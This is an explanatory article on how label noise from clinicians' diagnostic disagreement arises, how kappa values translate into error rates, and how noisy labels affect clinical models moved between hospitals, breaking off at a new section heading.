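# Noisy Diagnostic Labels from Expert Disagreement and Their Effect on Models Moved to New Clinical Settings

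## What is a noisy diagnostic label, and what does it mean to transfer a clinical model?

A diagnostic model is a computer program that estimates, from a scan, a tissue slide or a patient's record, how likely the patient is to have some condition. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which an algorithm takes many past cases, each paired with a diagnosis, and adjusts the model until its outputs match those diagnoses. The diagnosis attached to a case is its label. Labels come from ordinary medical work, so some are wrong, and clinicians often disagree about the label for the same case. Label noise is the difference between the labels in a dataset and the true (or best available) diagnoses. A model trained on noisy labels may later be used in another hospital, with different patients and diagnostic practices. The effect of the wrong labels there depends a good deal on how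 the errors arose and on what differs between the two settings.

A clinical model is transferred when, for example, one hospital trains it to detect pneumonia on its own chest X-rays and another hospital then installs it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network at Indiana University. The models were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect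 ranking gives 1. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at NIH, while the NIH model scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real loss.

### Where the labels come from

The study's labels came from reports that radiologists had written in the course of care, not from new diagnoses of the patients. Curators labelled the Indiana reports by hand, NIH used a program with handcrafted language rules, and for Mount Sinai the researchers trained a text classifier on 405 reports that they had labelled themselves.

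Each report records one clinician's judgement, based on the information available at the time. For pneumonia, that judgement is unreliable. Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, followed 1,385 adults whom residents at a German university hospital had diagnosed with pneumonia on arrival. Only about half still had the diagnosis at discharge. Most of the others were found to have a different lung condition, or heart or kidney disease. This share of unconfirmed diagnoses is probably near the high end of the range, since earlier studies found shares closer to 12% or 30%. The discharge diagnosis used to check the first one is also a clinician's judgement.

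Large datasets often take diagnoses from paperwork. Researchers commonly identify pneumonia patients by the diagnosis codes hospitals record at discharge, largely for billing, and *Enhancing Comparative Effectiveness Research With Automated Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* warns that misused codes produce both false positives and false negatives. In *The development of a novel natural language processing tool*, experts found pneumonia on 185 of 1,350 children's X-rays, while the codes identified 205 cases. The two sources must disagree on at least 20 children, and they could disagree on many more if missed cases and false alarms cancel out in the totals.

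Text extraction has a transfer problem of its own. *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system* describes 782 rules for finding pneumonia diagnoses in the notes of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Of the discharge summaries that the rules flagged there, 88.3% really did record pneumonia. At the University of Utah the figure was 65.5%, and 34 extra rules brought it up to 75.0%. (The rules held up on emergency notes and radiology reports.)

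Checking a code or an extracted label against the chart shows only whether it matches the chart. If the radiologist was wrong, a perfectly extracted label is wrong too. Checking the diagnosis itself requires a reference standard, which is a diagnosis that a study treats as correct, preferably one that does not depend on the image the model will read. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, test for this dependence by asking whether the label could have been different if the image had been edited beforehand. A radiologist's reading could have been different, but a pathology result from a biopsy could not, because the laboratory works from tissue. However, dermatologists biopsy only the skin lesions that look suspicious, so the patients with the most trustworthy labels are a skewed sample of everyone with a mole.

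Pneumonia is not routinely confirmed by biopsy, and the nearest substitute is a panel of experts. In *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 595,000 chest X-rays labelled from radiologists' routine reports. It reached an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out images with the same kind of label. They then tested it on 430 patients in Geneva and Paris whom a panel had diagnosed retrospectively, using CT scans, laboratory results and the later course of the illness. On these patients, its AUROCs were 0.738 and 0.735.

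The labels can't be blamed for the whole drop, because the 430 patients came from other hospitals and doctors already suspected all of them of having pneumonia, which makes their X-rays harder to classify than those of patients in general. But senior radiologists reading the same films scored only 0.717 to 0.782 against the panel, so at least part of the 0.985 probably measured how well the model reproduces what radiologists write. The panel isn't fully independent by Castro's test either, since its members could also see the X-rays.

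Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, reviewed 60 papers from 2016 to 2023 and found the same mixture across medicine. They attribute the noise mainly to the difficulty of the diagnoses, which is worse when annotators are tired or less experienced. Labels from machines and non-experts are another large source, and data-entry mistakes and the removal of identifying details add some more. Studies that measured how much clinicians disagree with each other or with their own earlier readings found rates between 5% and 40%. These are rates of disagreement, often reported as kappa (agreement beyond chance), and converting them into rates of wrong labels requires further assumptions.

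### Three kinds of label noise

Two probabilities describe the label errors for a yes-or-no diagnosis such as pneumonia. Let *m* be the chance that a patient with pneumonia is labeled "no pneumonia" (a miss), and *f* the chance that a patient without it is labeled "pneumonia" (a false alarm).

| True state | Label: pneumonia | Label: no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1 − *m* | *m* |
| No pneumonia | *f* | 1 − *f* |

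Noise is symmetric when *m* = *f* and both are the same for everyone. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the general form for *K* classes, in which a label stays the same with probability 1 − δ and changes to each of the other classes with probability δ/(*K* − 1). Noise is class-conditional when *m* and *f* may differ but every patient with the same true diagnosis has the same risk of being mislabeled. It is instance-dependent when that risk varies from patient to patient, so *m* and *f* in the table become *m*(*x*) and *f*(*x*), where *x* is all the information the model has about the patient.

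A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with pneumonia. Symmetric noise at 10% removes the label from 10 of those 100 and adds it to 90 of the other 900. The dataset now has 180 patients labeled with pneumonia, half of them wrongly, and the apparent prevalence has risen from 10% to 18%. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping prevalence constant when injecting noise, because otherwise an experiment mixes the effect of wrong labels with the effect of a changed class balance.

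Now suppose that A's clinicians are cautious about diagnosing pneumonia, missing 30% of cases and raising false alarms in 2% of patients without it. This is class-conditional noise, with 30 misses and 18 false alarms. There are fewer than half as many errors as in the symmetric case, but the labels now undercount pneumonia instead of overcounting it.

Finally, the same 30 misses could depend on the film. The clinicians might miss 3 of 60 patients with obvious pneumonia and 27 of 40 with faint signs. A model can then learn from the errors, roughly, that a faint shadow means no pneumonia. Theorists usually assume a limit on how frequent such errors can be. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires *m*(*x*) + *f*(*x*) < 1 for every *x*. In the faint group *m* is 0.675, so the condition holds as long as the false alarm rate on similar-looking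 films stays below 0.325. Above that, the label "pneumonia" would be evidence against pneumonia.

Researchers usually simulate label noise by flipping labels at random, which imitates symmetric noise. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes such flips as a simulation of unstructured annotation error. A typing error is a fair clinical example. The 2018 experiment that flipped 10% and 20% of intensive-care diagnoses also simulated this kind of noise. Clinicians' disagreements look much more like instance-dependent noise because they are concentrated in hard cases, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion* names medical image diagnosis as the canonical example. Wei and colleagues nonetheless found that researchers rarely simulate instance-dependent noise.

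*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) simulates label noise that is meant to depend on the image. It draws a flip rate for each image from a bell curve around the chosen average, then uses a trained network's predicted probabilities to pick which wrong class the image gets. This produces believable confusions with eight or nine classes, but with two classes there is only one wrong class to pick. Because the flip rate doesn't depend on the image either, the result is symmetric noise. Islam and colleagues avoid this by degrading the input (blurring a picture or deleting values from a table) and having a pool of classifiers relabel it, although they do so on everyday photographs, handwritten digits and census records rather than clinical data.

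### Moving the model

In machine learning, the source is the setting that supplied the training data, and the target is the setting where the model will be used. Hospital A is the source and hospital B is the target. Standard theory assumes that cases from both follow the same distribution. Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift* that this is false for medical images because human tissue, physicians' labelling and machine settings differ. External validation tests the finished model on data from an institution that took no part in training, while internal validation uses data from the source population.

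Hospital B can use the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on local cases. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, trained a model on 224,316 adult X-rays and fine-tuned it on 4,172 from children. This kind of fine-tuning needs labels from hospital B, so the model also learns from any errors in them.

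Castro and colleagues distinguish five kinds of change between datasets. For hospitals A and B, it is enough to compare their patients, equipment, disease prevalence and labelling conventions.

Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and NIH's were 47. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital from the X-ray alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films, partly because of the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Such a token is a shortcut feature when it predicts the label in the source but not in the target. Differences in equipment can also reduce accuracy by themselves. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer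 Imaging*, cite a 13-centre study of prostate MRI in which models lost 0.05 of AUROC on average when the scanner's maker or the imaging protocol changed.

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. By their labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. That gap is extreme, but large gaps are not rare. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 masses from Emory University were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 from Duke. A change in prevalence alone does not change the expected AUROC, because AUROC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, regardless of how many there are of each. But when films from several hospitals are pooled, differences in prevalence between the hospitals can affect AUROC. Zech and colleagues ranked the combined Mount Sinai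 and NIH films only by hospital, without using the images, and got an AUROC of 0.861.

The other common ranking measure, AUPRC, does change with prevalence. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged patients who are truly sick) against recall (the share of sick patients whom the model flags). Its chance level equals the prevalence, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains, so random guessing would score about 0.34 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. An AUPRC of 0.30 would be worse than guessing at Mount Sinai but 25 times the chance level at NIH. Statisticians disagree about whether this dependence on prevalence is an advantage. That paper argues that the precision-recall plot is more informative, while Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and gives no direct weight to healthy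 patients whom the model correctly does not flag.

Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about one in ten should have the condition. Ranking measures such as AUROC and AUPRC don't measure calibration, since dividing every predicted risk by 100 changes neither. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, calibration is also the aspect of performance that a new prevalence damages most readily. One summary of calibration is its slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. In Zech's comparisons, the slope ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH to 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai. Hospital B can correct much of the miscalibration by fitting a simple correction to the model's risks on local outcomes, which is called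 recalibration and doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

A labelling convention is the local rule, written or not, for when a finding counts as a diagnosis. The text classifier for Mount Sinai marked a film positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal rule than the other two sites applied. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% is probably due to this difference in rules. Zech and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in both rules and patients, but could not separate the two effects. Small differences in the rule can also change how a model compares with a radiologist. When Hofmeister and colleagues counted "possible" pneumonia in the Paris patients as no pneumonia, the model performed about as well as the radiologist. When they counted it as pneumonia, the model performed significantly better.

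A model that has correctly learned hospital A's labelling convention will appear to make errors at hospital B, even if nobody at either hospital mislabelled a patient by the local rule. Castro and colleagues see no general fix except recalibrating the labels or relabelling at least part of the data.

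## How often do clinicians disagree, and what error rate does that imply?

Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a specialist's review. A university breast pathology laboratory in Brazil had received the specimens for consultation or a second opinion between 2005 and 2010. The original pathologists diagnosed atypical ductal hyperplasia, a growth of abnormal cells in the milk ducts that is not cancer but raises the risk of it, in 74 specimens. The specialist agreed on 31 of the 74 and also diagnosed it in 20 specimens where the original pathologists had not.

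The two opinions match on 547 specimens, or 90%, which sounds much better than 31 out of 74. The gap comes from the 516 specimens in which neither reader saw the condition. Two readers who handed out the diagnosis at random, as often as these two did, would still agree on about 82% of specimens. Kappa removes that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for these specimens is (0.897 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.44, where 0.897 is the observed agreement and 0.815 is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Cohen's kappa is used for two readers and Fleiss' kappa for more than two. Psychiatric researchers use the closely related intraclass kappa.

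### Agreement by specialty

Jain and colleagues asked nine pathologists to sort 81 breast lesions into usual hyperplasia, atypical ductal hyperplasia and ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer that has not spread beyond the ducts). Their kappa was 0.34, according to CAP Today's *Anatomic Abstracts* (2012). All nine chose the same diagnosis for only nine of the 81 lesions.

Agreement on prostate cancer is a little better. Pathologists assign it a Gleason grade based on how far the glands have lost their normal structure. *Robust Medical Image Classification from Noisy Labeled Data* (Xue, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a public set of 333 tissue images graded by six pathologists, with Cohen's kappas between 0.4 and 0.6.

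Psychiatrists diagnose mainly from interviews and have no slide that a second clinician could re-read. In the field trials for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual of mental disorders, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports a kappa of 0.28 for major depression in adults, pooled over four centres with values from 0.13 to 0.42. At the Houston centre, 264 patients completed both interviews. Post-traumatic stress disorder reached 0.67 with the same method, so the interviews could produce better agreement on some diagnoses.

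Two clinicians can have a kappa of 0.28 and still agree about far more than 28% of patients. The kappas and prevalences at the four centres imply that the two clinicians gave the same answer (depressed or not) for roughly 65% to 77% of patients. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) states that psychiatrists in these trials agreed on major depression only 4–15% of the time, which can't be right as an overall rate of agreement.

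In intensive care, neurologists read the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, partly to find seizures that have no outward signs. In *Inter-rater agreement on identification of electrographic seizures and periodic discharges*, Halford, Shiau and colleagues (2015) had eight experts mark seizures and periodic discharges (abnormal waveforms that recur at fairly regular intervals) in thirty one-hour recordings. Seven of the experts read each recording. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58 for seizures and 0.38 for periodic discharges. Individual experts marked periodic discharges in anywhere from 27% to 90% of recordings.

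Newer EEG figures look better but are hard to compare with earlier ones. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, five reviewers classified 604 recordings. They agreed 70.5% of the time and scored 0.67 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure. However, about four-fifths of the recordings showed no epileptic abnormality, and AC1 corrects for chance much less than kappa does when one category dominates. If each reviewer put 80% of recordings in that category, chance would produce at least 64% agreement, and kappa would be at most 0.18. The agreement rate and AC1 also cover only the 572 recordings on which the reviewers reached a majority, which excludes the most contested ones.

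Experts sometimes agree almost perfectly. In *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*, two neurophysiologists classified 64 EEGs from 16 epilepsy patients and reached kappas between 0.87 and 1, perhaps because the categories were broad.

The lowest figure, 0.085, is for pneumonia. Sylolypavan and colleagues take it from Xia and Yetisgen-Yildiz, whose clinical annotators looked for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports. The annotators read the reports without the X-rays, so they were disagreeing about what a radiologist had meant. Sylolypavan and colleagues don't give the number of annotators or reports, so the figure deserves less weight than the others. But many pneumonia datasets also get their labels from readings of X-ray reports.

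In *CytoCrowd*, Si, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists to draw boxes around the notable cells in 446 microscope images and assign each box to one of 34 classes. Only 11.4% of the cells had boxes from all four pathologists, while 34.8% had a box from just one. These figures measure disagreement about which cells to diagnose, separate from any disagreement about the diagnosis itself.

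*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses grades from HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots answer health questions. For this test, 186 physicians judged whether answers met specific criteria, for example about emergency referral. They made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, usually two per case, and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They judged the criterion met about 77% of the time, which together with the disagreement rate gives a kappa of roughly 0.37. These are grades for a chatbot's answers rather than diagnoses, but the kappa is well within the range reported for diagnoses.

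Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, gave two oncologists 50 invented lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. The oncologists rated each proposal as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from the information given. They agreed on 34 cases (kappa 0.553). The researchers had chosen 30 of the 50 cases because AI systems disagreed about them, so ordinary cases would probably produce more agreement.

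Adjectives for kappa values are not much help because they vary between studies. A kappa of 0.5 is "weak" on the scale that Sylolypavan and colleagues use, "moderate" on the one in Halford's study and "good" in the DSM-5 trials.

### Why clinicians disagree

Sylolypavan and colleagues, who had 11 Glasgow intensive-care consultants label the same 60 cases, list four sources of inconsistent labels: insufficient information, insufficient expertise, slips and subjective judgement. Subjective judgement can be divided further, since two clinicians may apply different thresholds to the same findings, or the case may have no single right answer.

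Of the causes of disagreement, missing information has the best experimental support. When Jain's nine pathologists read the 81 lesions with an added stain that marks certain proteins in the cells, their kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.50. If the stain shows what a lesion really is, the diagnoses that changed were wrong labels, even if they were reasonable given the original slide.

The HealthBench data are consistent with this. A separate group process had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty in them. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, and on 13.2% when it had no uncertainty (an odds ratio of 2.55). When the only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity, they disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas take this as evidence that clinical ambiguity is not the main cause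 of disagreement. That inference is weak for diagnostic labels, because two physicians can easily agree that a chatbot handled an open question well and still choose different diagnoses if they have to pick one. The tags also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Missing information in a patient's record doesn't always produce a wrong label. Ashrafi and colleagues sorted the oncologists' 16 disagreements by cause, and seven involved missing clinical information. In these, the two oncologists applied different rules to the same incomplete record. One followed the benchmark's definitions, which required the patient's general fitness and earlier treatment, and the other accepted the molecular evidence without them. Three more disagreements were about a drug that regulators have approved for the patient's mutation but that may not be the best choice.

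In psychiatry, two diagnoses of the same patient can differ because the symptoms changed between interviews. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, and the DSM-5 field trials used two separate interviews. A patient could meet the criteria at one interview and not at the next, and both diagnoses would be correct when made. A dataset that kept only one of them would contain a correct label that could soon be out of date.

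Lack of expertise does lead to wrong labels, assuming the expert is right. The specialist in the Brazilian study rejected 43 of 74 diagnoses of atypical hyperplasia. Specimens are sent for a second opinion because the diagnosis is in doubt, so the rate in routine work should be lower. In Halford's study, pairs of experts who had both passed a certification test in EEG terminology agreed significantly more than pairs in which neither had. But the experts had chosen whether to take the test, and training people in one terminology can make them agree without making them more accurate.

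Slips are easiest to see when one person reads the same case twice. In Jain's study, pathologists' agreement with their own earlier readings had kappas of 0.56 to 0.88. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis on only 53% of breast biopsies with atypia. If a biopsy has one right diagnosis, at least one of two conflicting readings must be wrong. That assumption isn't safe for atypia, because a pathologist can read a borderline case either way on different days.

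Experts can dispute a label because they apply different thresholds. Periodic discharges have published criteria, but an expert still has to decide how regular a pattern must be to count, which probably explains some of the spread from 27% to 90% in Halford's study. The DSM-5 researchers describe a similar problem with patients who have several sets of symptoms. One clinician may diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another recognises the same symptoms but decides that the first diagnosis accounts for all of them. Either label is wrong only if a rule says which approach to take, and any such rule is part of the hospital's labelling convention.

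In HealthBench, by contrast, a physician's general strictness mattered little. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in the judgements to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to a remainder, which they interpret as case-specific noise. This overstates the noise because their model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers on which the physicians agreed. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement makes up closer to 60% of the variance. Most of that disagreement still doesn't come from some physicians being stricter than others.

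Finally, some cases have no single correct diagnosis. Breast lesions range continuously from harmless to malignant, and the diagnostic categories divide that range. Borgohain and Mariathas cite pathologists' 75.3% agreement with a reference diagnosis for breast biopsies overall and 48% for atypia, an intermediate category. More information or training might resolve some of these cases. For the others, the spread of opinion is the most accurate label available, and reducing it to one diagnosis loses information.

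### From disagreement to an error rate

If every disagreement came from a mistake, how many mistakes would there be? Suppose that the condition is either present or absent, and that each of two readers gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, independently of the other reader and of the case. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

*e*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *e*)*e* = 2*e*(1 − *e*).

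If two readers make independent errors on a yes-or-no diagnosis and each is wrong 10% of the time, they disagree on 18% of cases. If each is wrong 20% of the time, they disagree on 32% of cases and agree on the wrong answer in another 4%. This calculation does not yet account for prevalence.

It does affect kappa, through chance agreement. Let *p* be the prevalence and *q* the share of cases that a reader labels positive. That share consists of true positives and false alarms, so *q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. Two readers who labelled at random at that rate would disagree on 2*q*(1 − *q*) of cases. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of real to chance disagreement:

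κ = 1 − *e*(1 − *e*) / *q*(1 − *q*) = (*q* − *e*)(1 − *q* − *e*) / *q*(1 − *q*).

Since *q* = *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*), the first bracket equals *p*(1 − 2*e*) and the second equals (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*e*). This gives

κ = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*e*)² / *q*(1 − *q*).

When half the patients have the condition, *p* and *q* are both one half and the formula simplifies to κ = (1 − 2*e*)². The flip rates in the 2018 intensive-care experiment, 10% and 20%, then correspond to kappas of 0.64 and 0.36. The same error rate gives a much lower kappa when the condition is rare. At hospital A, where 10% symmetric noise at 10% prevalence made half of the positive labels false, *q* is 0.18, so two readers with that error rate would reach a kappa of 0.0576 / 0.1476, or about 0.39.

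| Error rate of each reader | Cases on which two readers disagree | Kappa at 50% prevalence | Kappa at 10% prevalence | False share of positive labels at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 32% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 0.36 | 0.17 | 69% |
| 30% | 42% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 79% |

Running the formula backwards turns a published kappa into an error rate. With balanced classes, *e* = (1 − √κ) / 2.

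| Judgement | Measured kappa | Implied error rate at 50% prevalence | Implied error rate at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in X-ray reports | 0.085 | 35% | 27% |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 24% | 14% |
| Breast lesions | 0.34 | 21% | 12% |
| Periodic discharges on EEG | 0.38 | 19% | 10% |
| Gleason grading | 0.4 to 0.6 | 18% to 11% | 10% to 5% |

The flip rates in the 2018 experiment are about right for single-reader labels on hard diagnostic questions, with 20% fitting a common condition and 10% a rare one. The implied error rate depends nearly as much on prevalence as on kappa, so a kappa published without the prevalence can't be converted to an error rate with any confidence. The raw disagreement rate is safer to convert. In HealthBench, pairs of raters disagreed on about 22% of cases, which implies an error rate near 13%, whereas applying the balanced formula to its kappa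 of 0.37 gives 20%.

The Brazilian specimens are a useful check because their prevalence was low and the full table is available. The general pathologists and the specialist disagreed on 63 specimens, or 10.3%. If they were equally error-prone, each was wrong about 5.5% of the time, and around half of the diagnoses of atypical hyperplasia were false. If the specialist was always right, the original reports were wrong 10.3% of the time, and 58% of their diagnoses of atypical hyperplasia were false. The estimated error rate for the original reports is nearly twice as high under the second assumption, and the agreement figures alone aren't enough to determine which assumption is right.

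### What breaks the conversion

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Readers tend to misread the same cases, and when they make the same mistake they agree. Suppose 875 of 1,000 films are so clear that nobody misreads them, and the other 125 are so misleading that each reader gets them wrong 80% of the time. Each reader is wrong on 100 films, or 10%. But two readers disagree on only 40 films (125 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and from that 4% disagreement the formula gives an error rate of about 2%, a fifth of the true rate. Pneumonia that shows on a CT scan but not on an X-ray would behave like this. The senior radiologists in Hofmeister's study could have agreed with each other perfectly and still been wrong about those patients, and a majority vote among them would not have helped.

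Differing thresholds instead make the estimate too high, because they create disagreement without mistakes and the formula counts all of it as error. Test sets that researchers fill with difficult cases also make it too high, at least when the result is applied to a hospital's ordinary patients. A single *e* also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Measured against the specialist, the original Brazilian reports missed 39% of the cases of atypical hyperplasia (20 of 51) but raised false alarms in only 8% of the specimens without it.

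If there are *K* equally common classes and errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, kappa is (1 − *eK*/(*K* − 1))². For the three kinds of breast lesion, a kappa of 0.34 then implies an error rate of 28%, instead of the 21% given by the two-class formula. This estimate is still rough, because pathologists mostly confuse neighbouring categories, and ordinary kappa counts those errors the same as confusing harmless with cancerous. Kappa also depends on the number of categories. CAP Today summarises a study in which three pathologists graded 110 precancerous lesions of the larynx under three classification systems. The highest kappa for any system was 0.28 with all its grades and 0.50 when the researchers merged the grades into two.

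The error rate *e* is meaningful only if each patient has a true diagnosis. The DSM-5 trials included a proposed new diagnosis, mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, whose pooled kappa in adults was −0.004. The formula converts a kappa of zero to an error rate of 50%, which assumes that each patient either had the condition or didn't, and that clinicians guessed at random. The researchers attribute the low kappa to clinicians in these specialist settings being unable to reliably separate the new category from major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. If they are right, there were no correct labels for the clinicians to get wrong or for data cleaning to recover.

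## What happened when 10% and 20% of intensive-care diagnoses were flipped?

In *Can Deep Clinical Models Handle Real-World Domain Shifts?*, Thiagarajan, Rajan and Sattigeri (2018) trained diagnostic models on one group of intensive-care patients and tested them on another. They built fourteen tests, in which the two groups differed in age, sex, race, diseases or data quality. In two of them, they also flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels at random to imitate the variability of experts' diagnoses, and left the test labels unchanged.

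*Understanding Behavior of Clinical Models under Domain Shifts* is the revised version, published in 2019 at KDD, a data-mining conference. It describes the loss at 10% as minimal and reports a further loss at 20%, with no figures in the text for either. The 2018 version gives figures, but they don't fit that description particularly well.

### Patients, labels and groups

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database from the intensive-care units of one Boston hospital. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues prepared them for machine learning in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (2017). The prepared dataset contains 41,902 stays, each a time series of 17 measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure, glucose and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside rating of consciousness). The model receives 76 numbers at each time step, which *Transfer Learning for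 Clinical Time Series Analysis using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) breaks down into 59 columns of values and 17 that mark missing measurements. There are more value columns than measurements because each categorical measurement takes up several columns.

The labels are 25 disease categories that Harutyunyan and colleagues made by grouping the hospital's diagnosis codes. The codes apply to a whole hospital admission and have no timestamps, so they don't show when a patient fell ill. The model therefore uses data from the entire stay to recognise a diagnosis that the hospital eventually recorded, which is easier than predicting it in advance.

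Since 99% of the patients had more than one diagnosis, Thiagarajan and colleagues simplified the task to a yes-or-no question: does this patient have any disease from a chosen group? They found the groups with the "information sieve", an algorithm that looks for diagnoses that go together. It starts from the total correlation of the diagnoses *X*₁ to *X*₂₅,

TC(*X*) = Σ *H*(*X*ᵢ) − *H*(*X*),

where the entropy *H* measures how unpredictable something is. If the diagnoses were independent, their separate entropies would add up to the entropy of the whole set and TC would be zero. The sieve constructs a hidden factor that accounts for as much of the total correlation as possible, then repeats the search on whatever the factor leaves unexplained. Diseases that contribute strongly to the same factor form a group.

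One group of diseases was mainly respiratory and another was mainly cardiac and renal. In the source set of 18,323 stays, a patient was positive if they had a disease from the respiratory group. In the target set of 23,579 stays, diseases from the cardiac and renal group also counted, and the model had been given no examples of those. The two sets total 41,902 stays, so they use every stay once. About 60% of patients were positive.

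This setup changes both the patients and the meaning of the label. A target patient with kidney failure and healthy lungs is labeled positive, but would be negative under the source's definition. A model that has learned to detect only respiratory disease can identify such patients only if cardiac and renal disease disturb the vital signs in roughly the way respiratory disease does.

### Training and results

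The model was a one-dimensional ResNet, a neural network that slides small filters along the time axis to detect patterns. Each of its seven residual blocks adds its result to its own input, which makes deep networks easier to train. Thiagarajan and colleagues trained the model on batches of 128 stays, half positive and half negative.

They also trained a second version with unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses the target patients' measurements but not their diagnoses. The method, VADA, pushes the network towards internal representations that look the same for source and target patients, and discourages decision boundaries that pass through dense clusters of patients.

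The 2018 results on the target patients use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the labels. An MCC of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers.

| Source labels flipped | Ordinary training: AUROC | AUPRC | MCC | With adaptation: AUROC | AUPRC | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
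| 10% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

With ordinary training, most of the loss in AUPRC came with the first 10% of flips and almost none with the next 10%. With adaptation, the model trained on 10% wrong labels did better than the one trained on the original labels. The 2018 version describes this as a surprising improvement in generalisation. The published version dropped the claim of an improvement. Its scores may come from new runs, since its AUPRC across all the shifts ranged from 0.65 to 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 in the 2018 version.

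The adapted model's AUROC rises by 0.03 at 10% and then falls by 0.14 at 20%. This zigzag is more likely to come from chance, since the team reported one score per condition and no repeated runs, than from label noise reducing overfitting, which can occasionally help a network. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) reports standard errors of up to 0.009 in AUROC for ordinarily trained intensive-care models. Those are errors of an average over several runs, so single runs vary more, and the random choice of which labels to flip adds further variation. A drop of 0.05 at 20% is probably real. The differences between 10% and 20% with ordinary training (0.02 in AUROC, 0.01 in AUPRC) could easily be chance, and MCC moves in the opposite direction.

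### How large is a loss of 0.05?

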